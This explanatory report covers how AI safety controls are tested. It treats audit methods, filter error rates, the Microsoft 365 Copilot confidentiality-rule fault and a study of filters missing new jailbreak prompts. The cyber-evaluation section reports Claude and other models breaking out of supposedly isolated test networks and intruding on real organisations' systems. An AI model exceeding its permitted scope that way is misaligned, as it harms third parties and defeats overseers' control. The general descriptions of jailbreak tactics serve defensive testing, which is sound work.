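# Testing AI Guardrails and Safety Controls

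## Safety controls and what it means to test one

A safety control is a measure that the maker or operator of an AI system puts in place to prevent or detect a stated harm. The industry also calls these measures "guardrails" and "safeguards". Examples include a program that blocks requests for weapon-making instructions and a rule that keeps an AI office assistant out of the payroll folder. Financial auditors and computer-security assessors were checking such measures long before chatbots existed, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

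*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warns that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. Buyers, regulators and users therefore need to know how often a given control fails and under what conditions, not just whether one exists.

### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to generate text. The assistant can search company files and draft email. An employee asks it to find a colleague's disciplinary record and write the colleague a message that will frighten him into resigning. The assistant should provide neither the record nor the message, so the request tests nearly every control in the product.

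The request first goes through the account check, where the company's sign-in system establishes who is asking and attaches an identity to the request, including a name, department and account status. A consumer product might also check age or payment. Every later decision about what this person may see depends on that identity.

The next control, the input filter, is a content filter that checks requests before the main model receives them. A content filter is a program, often itself a model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The input filter may well catch the threat, but it cannot determine whether this employee is allowed to open that file.

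If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it. Developers typically train models to refuse by having people rate sample answers, then adjusting the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. GAO lists this use of human feedback as a known mitigation, along with filtering user instructions and using separate AI models to detect attacks.

Suppose the model does not decline, and issues a search of the personnel files. Now the permissions apply. The file system compares the employee's identity with the list of people who may open the record, finds no match and returns nothing. Permissions on tools work the same way: the mail system might accept drafts from the assistant and reject any attempt to send. (In some products the search runs before the model sees anything, so the order of the layers varies.)

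An output filter then checks the draft answer before the employee sees it. It can catch what the input filter missed, since a mildly worded request may still produce a menacing letter. Finally, the system logs the exchange. Staff or software review the logs, and an account that keeps making such requests is suspended. This monitoring comes too late to stop the first attempt, but the account check then blocks further requests from the suspended account.

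An article in SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, divides the controls differently. It uses a scheme with nine control points, which separates, for example, retrieving documents from assembling material for the model. The article proposes no separate tests for two of the layers described above, monitoring and identity. It assumes that someone has already verified the identity system, for the good reason that a search system cannot enforce a boundary that the identity system has drawn wrongly. But a company that followed only this article would never test its own sign-in rules or suspensions.

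### Tendencies and rules

Training a language model to refuse certain requests makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model produces text by drawing one fragment at a time from a probability distribution, and training shifts the probabilities towards refusal for requests that resemble those in the training material. The model can therefore refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, and rewording the request changes the odds. GAO attributes this weakness to the fact that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. Attackers exploit this by, for instance, asking the model to play a role or moving a conversation towards the harmful point in small steps that each look innocent.

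A permission check is a rule enforced by ordinary code, which compares an identity with a list and gives the same result for the same person and file however anyone phrases the request. It can still fail if someone put the wrong name on the list, if the assistant reaches the file through a search index that doesn't check the list, or if the assistant searches with its own account, which has broader access than the employee's. These faults tend to recur every time until someone fixes them.

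Tendencies and rules need different tests. To measure a tendency, a tester sends many requests, varies the wording, repeats the runs and reports a rate. One refusal proves almost nothing, and occasional lapses are expected. To check a rule, the tester works through every combination of role, class of file and route by which the assistant can reach the file. Even one confidential record shown to someone without permission is a defect that needs an explanation, so a 99% success rate would be a poor result.

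If a tester is testing the rule and the model declines to search the personnel files, the tester has learnt something about the model but nothing about the file permissions. In an enforcement test, the tester has the model, or a script standing in for it, attempt the forbidden action to see whether the system blocks it. SC Media similarly argues that controls on document retrieval should act at the query, before any content reaches the model, and that testing how well the model copes with bad content leaves this earlier layer unverified. The article also describes a harder case, in which each tool call is authorised on its own but the sequence ends in a system outside the assistant's remit. Testers have to check enforcement at every step of such a chain, not just at the end.

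Two common controls are easy to misclassify. Developers often give a model standing written instructions, such as never to reveal personnel records. The model follows these only as reliably as it follows any other text, so they need to be tested as tendencies, even though they look like rules. A content filter needs both kinds of test. A tester can confirm that it runs on every request by checking each route a request can take, but has to measure how often its verdicts are right.

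### Design and operation

Auditors divide the question of whether a control works into two questions. The clearest statement of this division is in *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting. The PCAOB sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States.

In a test of design, the auditor determines whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. In a test of operation, the auditor determines whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

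The input filter can fail in its design or in its operation. If it reads only what the employee types, it will miss every request placed in an uploaded document, even if it runs perfectly all year. This is a design failure, and fixing it requires a new filter. If the design covers uploads, but an engineer switched the filter off for the mobile app during an outage and forgot to switch it on again, the design is sound and the operation has failed. Fixing that requires correcting the setting and finding a better way to record changes.

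The PCAOB ordinarily accepts a walkthrough as a test of a control's design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems the staff use. The example above traced the employee's request in a similar way, but on paper. More generally, the board ranks four ways to test whether a control is effective, from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. For a content filter, the weakest evidence would be an engineer's assurance that it works, and the strongest would be the results of requests the tester sent.

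Several finer points in the standard carry over with little change:

- Testing over a longer period gives more evidence than testing over a shorter one, and testing close to the date of the company's own assessment gives more than testing months before.
- A control can deviate now and then and still count as effective, since internal control offers reasonable assurance and never certainty.
- It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does.
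- Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. A fixed test set, meaning a list of prompts that someone wrote in advance and does not change in response to the control, lacks this quality.

The board also lets auditors skip testing redundant controls, unless redundancy is itself an objective. In AI, it normally is. A developer who justifies an imperfect filter by pointing to the layers behind it is relying on redundancy, so each of those layers needs its own test.

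The analogy with auditing is weaker for model-based filters. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to be less risky than one that relies on a person, if the surrounding computer systems are in order. That is reasonable for a permission check. A model-based filter is also automated, but it makes judgements about meaning, and the PCAOB counts the significance of a control's judgements among the factors that affect its risk. An auditor who treated such a filter as ordinary reliable software would test it too little.

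### Examine, interview, test

Computer-security assessors have a parallel scheme in SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) guide to assessing security and privacy controls. NIST issued the guide's fifth revision in 2022 and updated it in August 2025 (NIST, 2022, 2025). Assessors who use it gather evidence by examining, interviewing and testing.

Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt the scheme for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information, and define its three methods. Examining means reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing the thing under assessment, and interviewing means discussing it with individuals or groups. Testing means exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour.

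To examine the content filter, an assessor would read the policy that defines harmful requests, the setting for how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, the record of changes to that setting, and a sample of the logs. In an interview, the assessor might ask the on-call engineer what happens when the filter is slow to respond. Suppose the engineer answers that the request then goes through unfiltered so that users don't have to wait, which no document mentions. The assessor can test this by deliberately slowing the filter down and sending a request that it ought to block. A broader test would send a large set of requests and compare the filter's decisions with the expected results, which requires people to have labelled each request harmful or harmless beforehand.

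Each method also varies in depth (rigour and detail) and coverage (how much of the system the assessor looks at). NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which goes with earlier revisions of the guide, grades the reading of documents from "review", a search for required content and obvious errors, through "study" to "analyze". It grades coverage from a basic representative sample to a sufficiently large one. A shallow test of the filter might use a few dozen English requests typed into the web page. A deeper one would add other languages, the mobile app, uploaded files and long conversations.

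The organisation and its assessors choose which methods to use. Ross and Pillitteri do not say how many methods an assessment should use, so a favourable finding can in principle rest on documents and conversations, without anyone having sent the filter a request. When a company announces that it has assessed its safeguards, it is worth finding out which of the three methods it used.

### A requirement that a tester can check

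Testing a safety control requires a requirement that specifies a harm, a control and a threshold. "The assistant is safe" specifies none of these. If a tester sends 100 requests for threatening letters and the filter blocks 93, the developer can call the assistant safe because most were blocked, while a critic can call it unsafe because seven got through. Further testing will not settle the argument, because the requirement doesn't define what counts as safe.

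Here is a testable requirement for the same filter, with invented numbers:

> The input filter runs on every request from every app, including uploaded files. It blocks at least 95% of requests for threats against an identifiable person, as the usage policy defines them, and no more than 1% of harmless requests. If the filter does not return a result within two seconds, the request does not reach the model.

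Ross and Pillitteri show how to break such a text into statements that an assessor can check one by one. In their example, which concerns accounts with administrator powers, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold these privileged accounts, whether it restricts the accounts to them, and whether it requires the holders to use ordinary accounts for work unrelated to security. The definition comes first because nobody can check a restriction to "authorised staff" without a list of who they are. The assessor then marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding also covers cases in which the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so an outside tester can record it when a developer refuses access to the logs needed for a decision.

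The filter's requirement can be divided into separate questions in the same way. Does the usage policy define a threat? Does the filter run on all routes? Does it meet the two percentages? Does a request stop when the filter times out? A tester could conclude that the filter runs on all routes and handles timeouts correctly but blocks too few threats, and the developer would know what to fix. This conclusion would not cover self-harm, weapons, or a determined attacker who keeps rewording a request until it passes, unless the requirement includes them.

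### Counting the errors

Suppose the tester sends the filter 1,000 labelled requests, again with invented results.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 16 | 784 | 800 |

The 20 harmful requests that got through are false negatives, so the false-negative rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The 16 harmless requests that the filter blocked are false positives, so the false-positive rate is 16 out of 800, or 2%. The filter misses both targets because it blocks 90% of harmful requests, below the required 95%, and twice as many harmless requests as allowed.

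Reporting overall accuracy can make the same results look better. The correct verdicts, 180 and 784, give an accuracy of 96.4%, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 80% on this set because most of the requests are harmless. Neither error rate is informative without the other. Most filters give each request a score and block those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more threats but also blocks more harmless requests, so a developer can improve either error rate by letting the other get worse.

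Testers who act as attackers usually report an attack success rate, which is commonly counted either by attempt or by goal. If the 200 harmful requests were 20 goals, each tried in ten wordings, then 20 successes would give a rate of 10% by attempt. If those successes fell on 12 of the 20 goals, the rate by goal would be 60%, which is closer to what a patient attacker would experience. The rate also depends on what counts as success. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so the rate for the filter alone can be well above the rate for the whole product. All these figures are estimates from a limited sample. The burden of false alarms in daily use also depends on how rare harmful requests are in real traffic.

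### Capability evaluations, vulnerability hunts and paperwork

Developers also publish results that are easy to mistake for tests of a control. In a capability evaluation, researchers measure what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack software. They may switch off the safeguards so that refusals do not hide the model's abilities. The result indicates how much harm a failed control could let through, but not how often the control fails.

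Vulnerability hunters look for any way in. One success proves that a hole exists, but a search that finds nothing may mean either that the control is strong or that the hunters had too little time. SC Media points out that hunters and control testers use many of the same adversarial techniques, but hunters establish whether particular attacks work, while control testers establish whether a particular boundary holds. In its example, which names no organisation, an assistant for internal documents passed its vulnerability scan and then returned classified files to people without clearance. Nobody had tested whether the search system enforced their authorisation.

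Burt, Maietta and Posniewski make a related complaint about red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They argue that red-teaming misses most of the risks in ordinary use because it concentrates on malicious input. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, and offer no data. The table of counts still supports a version of their point, since a team that sends only attacks can never find a false positive.

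When NIST released the draft of its current assessment guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it warned that control assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". A compliance review can confirm that a policy exists, that a manager signed it and that it covers the right subjects. To find out whether the policy has any effect, a tester has to put the system in the situation each rule was written for and watch what happens, as SC Media recommends. An access rule can be configured correctly and still not be enforced, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

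## Access rules that were set but not enforced: Microsoft 365 Copilot and misconfigured test networks

In January 2026, Microsoft customers began to report that Copilot Chat, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that answers questions about a user's own mail and files, was summarising emails that it should have left alone. In a notice to administrators quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft acknowledged that the emails carried a confidentiality label and that a rule to protect them was in place. Microsoft tracked the fault as service advisory CW1226324.

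### How the label and the rule should work

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential" or "Personal", on a file or an email. Each organisation chooses its own labels and defines what they mean. A label alone gives only partial protection from Copilot. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), from the specialist site for administrators Office 365 for IT Pros, notes that with basic label protection Copilot Chat could still show a labelled document's metadata, which is information about the document rather than its contents.

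An organisation that wants more protection can add a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule, which is designed to keep sensitive information from going where it shouldn't. Under the Copilot rule, if an item carries a chosen label, Copilot must not use its content in an answer. In Microsoft's example, a fictional company called Contoso writes a rule for two of its five labels, "Personal" and "Highly Confidential", to keep private information out of Copilot's summaries.

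User permissions are a separate control from the DLP rule. Copilot handles every request with the permissions of the person who typed it, so it should never use a file that person could not open. The DLP rule also stops Copilot from using some files the person can open. For example, a payroll manager may be allowed to read a salary review labelled "Highly Confidential", but Copilot should not summarise it for her.

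The rule has limits, which Microsoft sets out in its documentation:

- It covers emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, but not calendar invitations.
- It covers stored files only if they are in SharePoint Online or OneDrive for Business, Microsoft's two cloud stores.
- DLP cannot scan a file that a user uploads straight into a prompt.
- A change to a rule can take up to four hours to have an effect in Copilot.

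Testers need this list because a confidential email in an answer is a defect, while a confidential calendar invitation is a known gap. The wording is unclear about drafts. A literal reader could conclude that the rule doesn't cover them because they haven't been sent, but Microsoft's advisory treated their exposure as a fault.

Microsoft built up this coverage in stages, starting with documents. According to Microsoft's *MC1059677* (2025), a notice to administrators, the rule was due to reach Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint as a preview in mid-May 2025 and as a finished feature in late June. Emails followed between June and September, according to *Microsoft Purview* (2025), the IT firm itelio's repost of another Microsoft notice.

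Enforcement could also depend on where an item was stored. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that the rule had reached only files in SharePoint and OneDrive because the service that looked up a file's label used its address in one of those stores, and a file on a laptop has no such address. Microsoft had documented this design limit, and its remedy was to have the Office program pass the label on directly. The email fault also depended on location, but it was a failure in operation. An administrator looking at the rule on a settings page would have seen no sign of either problem.

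### Two folders

The label and the rule failed for emails in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in those folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the inbox was safe.

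This pattern makes the fault easy to miss. When one employee sends another a confidential email, the system keeps copies in the sender's Sent Items and the recipient's inbox. An administrator could have tested the rule by sending a labelled message to a colleague and asking Copilot about it from the colleague's account. The rule would have worked there, but Copilot could still have summarized the message when asked from the sender's account.

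Sent Items may also contain many messages written by other people, since replies often include the earlier messages in a thread. TechRadar presumes that Copilot could therefore read whole threads, including incoming messages. Microsoft's advisory, as quoted in the press, neither confirms this nor rules it out.

Customers noticed the fault first and reported it on 21 January. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February. On 10 February, it said that it was still rolling out a fix across its servers and that users had confirmed the fix worked. It expected to finish by 24 February, when it promised another update. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* includes a later statement that Microsoft had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

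Even attentive customers could overlook the problem. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros learnt of it from a reader's comment, although according to the advisory it affected his own tenant, meaning his organisation's separate portion of Microsoft's service. By the time he ran a test, his tenant had already received the fix.

### Whether anyone saw what they should not have

A Microsoft spokesperson told the news site BleepingComputer that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). This is plausible, because Copilot works within the user's permissions and people wrote most of what is in their own Sent Items and Drafts. No published account describes an employee reading a stranger's mail. Office 365 for IT Pros concedes that drafts matter less than sent mail, because the author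 has not yet shared them, but adds that Copilot should still not violate the policy.

But the statement is about permissions, and the control that failed was the DLP rule. As Underhill points out, Microsoft designed Copilot to exclude protected content from its searches and summaries, but Copilot did not exclude it. The rule only blocks items that the user could already open, so it would have no purpose if permissions were all that mattered. Microsoft introduced the rule as a way to stop Copilot from processing labelled files and so reduce "oversharing" through AI.

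An organisation may have good reasons to restrict processing as well as access. An employee can paste a summary into a document that has no label. Permissions in large organisations are often broader than anyone intended, so a file may be open to hundreds of people who would never have found it without a search tool. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI system will handle the client's papers, and a summary breaks that promise even if only the lawyer who wrote the original email reads it. How much the Copilot fault mattered therefore depended on why a customer had set the rule. Microsoft's answer is largely reassuring for a customer worried about snooping colleagues, but it doesn't address the law firm's broken promise to its client.

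Using the terms from the previous section, an assessor would mark the DLP rule "other than satisfied" and, if Microsoft's account is right, the permissions "satisfied". Merging the two into one finding about confidential email would hide the DLP rule's failure.

### What Microsoft had not explained

Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* noted that Microsoft had not said how many customers were affected. Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats at the time, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, but that figure is a poor guide to the scale of the fault because it could affect only organisations that had set up the rule and had labelled mail in the two folders.

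It is also unclear when the fault began. Windows Report cites Microsoft as saying that the problem had occurred since late January, which would point to a recent software change. But customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and outlets repeating the story could easily have confused the date of discovery with the date of origin. On 19 February, Office 365 for IT Pros still considered it an open question whether the error had always existed or a change had introduced it, and called on Microsoft to publish a post-incident report.

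Microsoft only began extending the rule to emails in June 2025, so it could have been failing for emails for at most a little under eight months before customers reported the problem. "Code issue" could mean that the fault was there from the start or that a later change introduced it. In the first case, Microsoft shipped a rule that had never worked for two standard mail folders, and a single test at launch would have exposed it. In the second, the launch test would have passed, and only a repeat test would have caught the problem.

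Office 365 for IT Pros asks how Microsoft tests its software before release, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items and checking that folder looks easy. Microsoft may have run such a test under conditions in which the fault did not appear, but the published accounts don't show whether it did.

### Planting a test message

The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix by sending an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled "Confidential", and then asking Copilot Chat what it knew about the project. Copilot's answer mentioned an internal reference but withheld the content as sensitive. Because he had invented the project, the email was Copilot's only possible source, and a failure of the rule would have disclosed nothing of value.

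A test with one message and one question shows only that the rule worked on that occasion for that copy of the email. To find a fault that affects only some folders, the tester has to plant a message in the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, deleted mail, the archive and at least one folder that the user has created. Each message should contain a different invented fact. If the Project Bunny budget is £41,300 in the Drafts copy and £58,700 in the Sent Items copy, the figure in Copilot's answer shows which folder leaked.

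For each labelled message, the tester also needs a matching unlabelled one about a different invented project. Comparing Copilot's answers about the two shows whether an empty answer means that Copilot applied the rule or that it didn't find the message, perhaps because new mail had not yet reached the search index.

| Fact from labelled message | Fact from unlabelled twin | What the tester can conclude |
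|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Returned | The rule worked for this folder and this way of asking |
| Returned | Returned | The rule did not work |
| Withheld | Missing | Nothing yet, because Copilot may not be searching the folder |
| Returned | Missing | The rule did not work, and the search is unreliable too |

The test also covers the entry points, the places where a user can ask Copilot a question. Underhill lists Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote as programs with Copilot Chat, and Microsoft also extends the rule to ready-made agents within Copilot. The advisory concerned the "work" tab of Copilot Chat, so a tester who tried only the Copilot panel in Word might have missed the fault. Six folders and six entry points give 36 combinations, or 72 questions with the twins included. One person could ask them all in an afternoon, or a script could run them overnight.

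Before starting, the tester has to write down what counts as a pass. In March 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros praised the rule because users saw no trace of the protected document. In the Project Bunny test, Copilot disclosed that the message existed. Microsoft's current documentation allows a protected item to appear among an answer's citations as long as Copilot does not use its content. The Project Bunny answer would therefore fail a test that required silence but pass one based on the documentation. A citation to an email entitled "Closure of the Leeds office" gives away most of the secret, so it is sensible to put one invented fact in the subject line and another in the body, and to record separately whether each comes back.

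The access rule is ordinary software, but the tester sees its effects through a language model, which might receive the protected text and not repeat it. Asking for a specific fact ("What is the budget for Project Bunny?") and repeating the question in different words both reduce the risk of missing a leak. Windows Report says the wrongful summaries occurred "in certain cases", which is another reason not to rely on one attempt. If the logs record which items Copilot retrieved for each answer, they are better evidence than the answer itself.

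A test run at launch goes out of date as the product changes. Microsoft's *MC1139489* (2025) announced that Copilot Chat users in Outlook would be able to add an email to a question by typing a slash, with release scheduled between October 2025 and March 2026. The feature gave Copilot a new way to reach emails in the same months as the fault, though no evidence connects the two. Microsoft told administrators that they needed to take no action. A customer who reran the planted-message test after each such notice would have run it several times that winter. Suppliers also change their software without notice, so the test should run on a fixed schedule too, perhaps weekly. The planted messages can stay where they are, with a register so that nobody mistakes Project Bunny for a real project. After any change to the rule, the tester should allow for the four-hour delay before asking Copilot again.

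A customer who ran the full set of tests while the fault was present would very probably have found it, since Sent Items and Drafts are on any list of standard folders. The method works less well when the list itself has gaps. If the tester forgets shared mailboxes, or Microsoft adds an entry point that nobody notices, the results will look complete when they are not. The tester should draw up the list from the product's actual settings and release notes, because the rule's own documentation covers only the places its designers thought of.

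### Test networks that nobody had checked

In July 2026, it emerged that some developers of the most advanced models had also relied on a boundary without checking it. Before releasing a model, developers run cyber evaluations, in which the model tries to break into practice systems, to learn how dangerous its skills are. As in other capability evaluations, testers switch off many of the usual safeguards, so much of the safety depends on keeping the practice network disconnected from the real internet.

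Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, believed that it had this isolation and stated in the exercise instructions that there was no internet access. But the environments, supplied by the security firm Irregular, had live internet access, and as a result Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither had known about.

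The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. It began looking after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Copilot's users could see the wrong summaries on their screens, but nobody was watching these exercises closely enough to notice that the boundary was missing.

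Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and traced the incidents to six of them, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only runs that led to a known intrusion. The isolation could have failed in far more runs, because a network can stay open for thousands of runs without the model trying to use it.

Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet during exercises that Irregular ran and had meant to isolate. Meta has disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

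A short script could have checked the configuration. It runs on the practice machine before the model starts and tries to contact a web server that the testers own. That attempt should fail, and the server's log should stay empty. The script also contacts the one outside service that the exercise needs, the connection to the model itself, and this attempt should succeed. If it fails too, the testers cannot tell whether the network is sealed or the script is broken. The two attempts correspond to the planted email and the unlabelled twin. Anthropic said that one measure that could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, was to carefully validate every route to the internet before the evaluations began.

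### What Anthropic and the UK institute changed

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It has since resumed both under new practices, which it asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

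- The environment has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation, not just when the environment is first built.
- The partner has the model itself probe the environment for weaknesses beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- The instructions set limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") where they used to make claims ("You do not have internet access").
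- A monitor watches each run, and if the model goes beyond the permitted scope it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Verification before every evaluation most directly addresses what went wrong. The new wording helps because a false claim about the network can mislead a model about its environment, but it does not enforce access rules. Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect attempts to probe or leave a test environment and block them before they run.

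Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its test environment. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to outside harm. These misconfigurations make it hard to treat the open network at Irregular as one supplier's mistake. The findings are Anthropic's own, and at the end of August it was still planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

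The company also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. By the end of August it described both kinds of failure. Checking the network is worthwhile under either explanation, because a sealed network would have kept the models away from the three organisations whatever the models' reasoning.

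The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to match the conditions of a real attacker. The network was set up as AISI intended, so it would have passed a configuration check. An auditor would call this a design failure. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

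AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs the exercises and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI had made these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access for an exercise, which was previously the default in cyber testing. Finer network controls also allow testers to check access more exactly. When an exercise needs some access, the tester can confirm that the practice machine reaches every destination on a permitted list and cannot reach a server that is not on it.

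## Filters and defences that passed fixed tests and failed new ones

A tester can check every destination on a permitted list but can only try a sample of prompts on a content filter, because people can word a harmful request in endless ways. The filter's score therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are public test sets that many researchers share. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, introduces a new filter and compares it with competing filters on ten public sets of general prompts and two more that cover other languages.

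These sets are public, so the people who build filters can read them in advance. Two studies from late 2025 tested filters and defences with new prompts, or with prompts that an attacker kept revising.

### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available filters from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. He left out commercial filters, including Anthropic's, because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. He ran each filter once on each of 1,445 prompts in 21 categories and counted how often its verdict matched the prompt's label.

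Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections. About 800 of those were harmful, mostly jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its rules forbid. The other 500 were ordinary requests people had made to an assistant. Young added 145 new prompts and labelled 135 of them harmful and 10 harmless. Of the harmful ones, 47 were framed as research questions and 28 as business or corporate security enquiries. The remaining 60 fell into six groups of ten: emotional manipulation, direct attempts to override instructions, requests buried in longer scenarios, borderline questions, mental-health crises and openly dangerous requests.

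Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least, by 6.5 points.

These gaps can be misleading because accuracy counts harmless prompts too. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that blocks very little would score much better on the public set even if it had memorised nothing. The last two columns below remove this effect. They are estimates from Young's published totals and assume each filter handled the ten new harmless prompts about as well as the other harmless ones.

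| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

After adjusting for the mix of prompts, LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap between old and new prompts shrinks to about three points. It let most harmful prompts through in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard do not shrink, so the mix of prompts does not explain them.

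### Memorised or just harder

One possible explanation is contamination, when test prompts or close copies of them end up in a filter's training data, with or without any intent to cheat. The filter may then recognise the prompts without having learnt much about the harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor put into service in March 2026. Sangfor's staff wrote most of the roughly 200,000 training records, and the rest came from public safety benchmarks. A high score on those benchmarks would now be weak evidence of how well the filter works. Between April and June, Sangfor's monitoring found several threats that the filter missed, including three new jailbreak techniques.

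That shows how contamination can arise, but not that it happened to Qwen3Guard. Young's new prompts also put the request in a plausible professional setting, whereas the public ones tend to ask for something harmful outright. A filter could fail on the new prompts even if its developers had never seen a benchmark.

Young's own results give some support to this second explanation. Across all the filters, error rates on the categories of JailbreakBench, a well-known public benchmark, ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%. On two other collections of jailbreaks, which were also public, the error rates were about 55% and 57%.

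Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one borderline prompt, someone asks which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a death in the family asks for a refund. A filter that lets these through may be doing what its developer intended, but Young counts this as an error. He reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed very closely, but people can agree on a label that a particular product's usage policy would not support.

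Young concedes that he cannot prove contamination, and that the fall could also come from a different kind of prompt or from filters that had learnt a style of prompt. A cleaner experiment would pair every public prompt with two new ones that have the same goal, one just as blunt and one disguised. If a filter caught the public prompt but missed the new blunt one, memorisation would be the likely cause. If it caught both blunt prompts but missed the disguised one, the likely cause would be the disguise.

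*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the firm Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 unseen prompts. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.) But Protect AI built the detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material a model reads, which make it act against its user's intent. The unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench and are plain requests, half of them harmful. A detector for hidden instructions could flag none of them and still be working properly, so the zero may only show that the two tests measured different things.

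### How much weight one preprint can carry

Young is the sole author, and the paper is a preprint. It contains inconsistencies that a reviewer would probably have queried. The list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, apparently because it includes 100 harmless ones that he did not use. The text reports a fall for all ten filters, but the table of falls covers nine. One passage has Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B letting through 12.5% of harmful prompts, while the main results imply about half. (He may have counted unreadable answers separately in the first figure, but he doesn't explain the difference.)

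He also wrote the new prompts himself, in styles he expected to succeed, and has withheld the detailed templates. Keeping them private stops attackers from using them and keeps them out of future training data, but it also prevents other researchers from checking most of the labels. The new set's margin of error, plus or minus 8.2 points, accounts for the small number of prompts but not for how he chose them.

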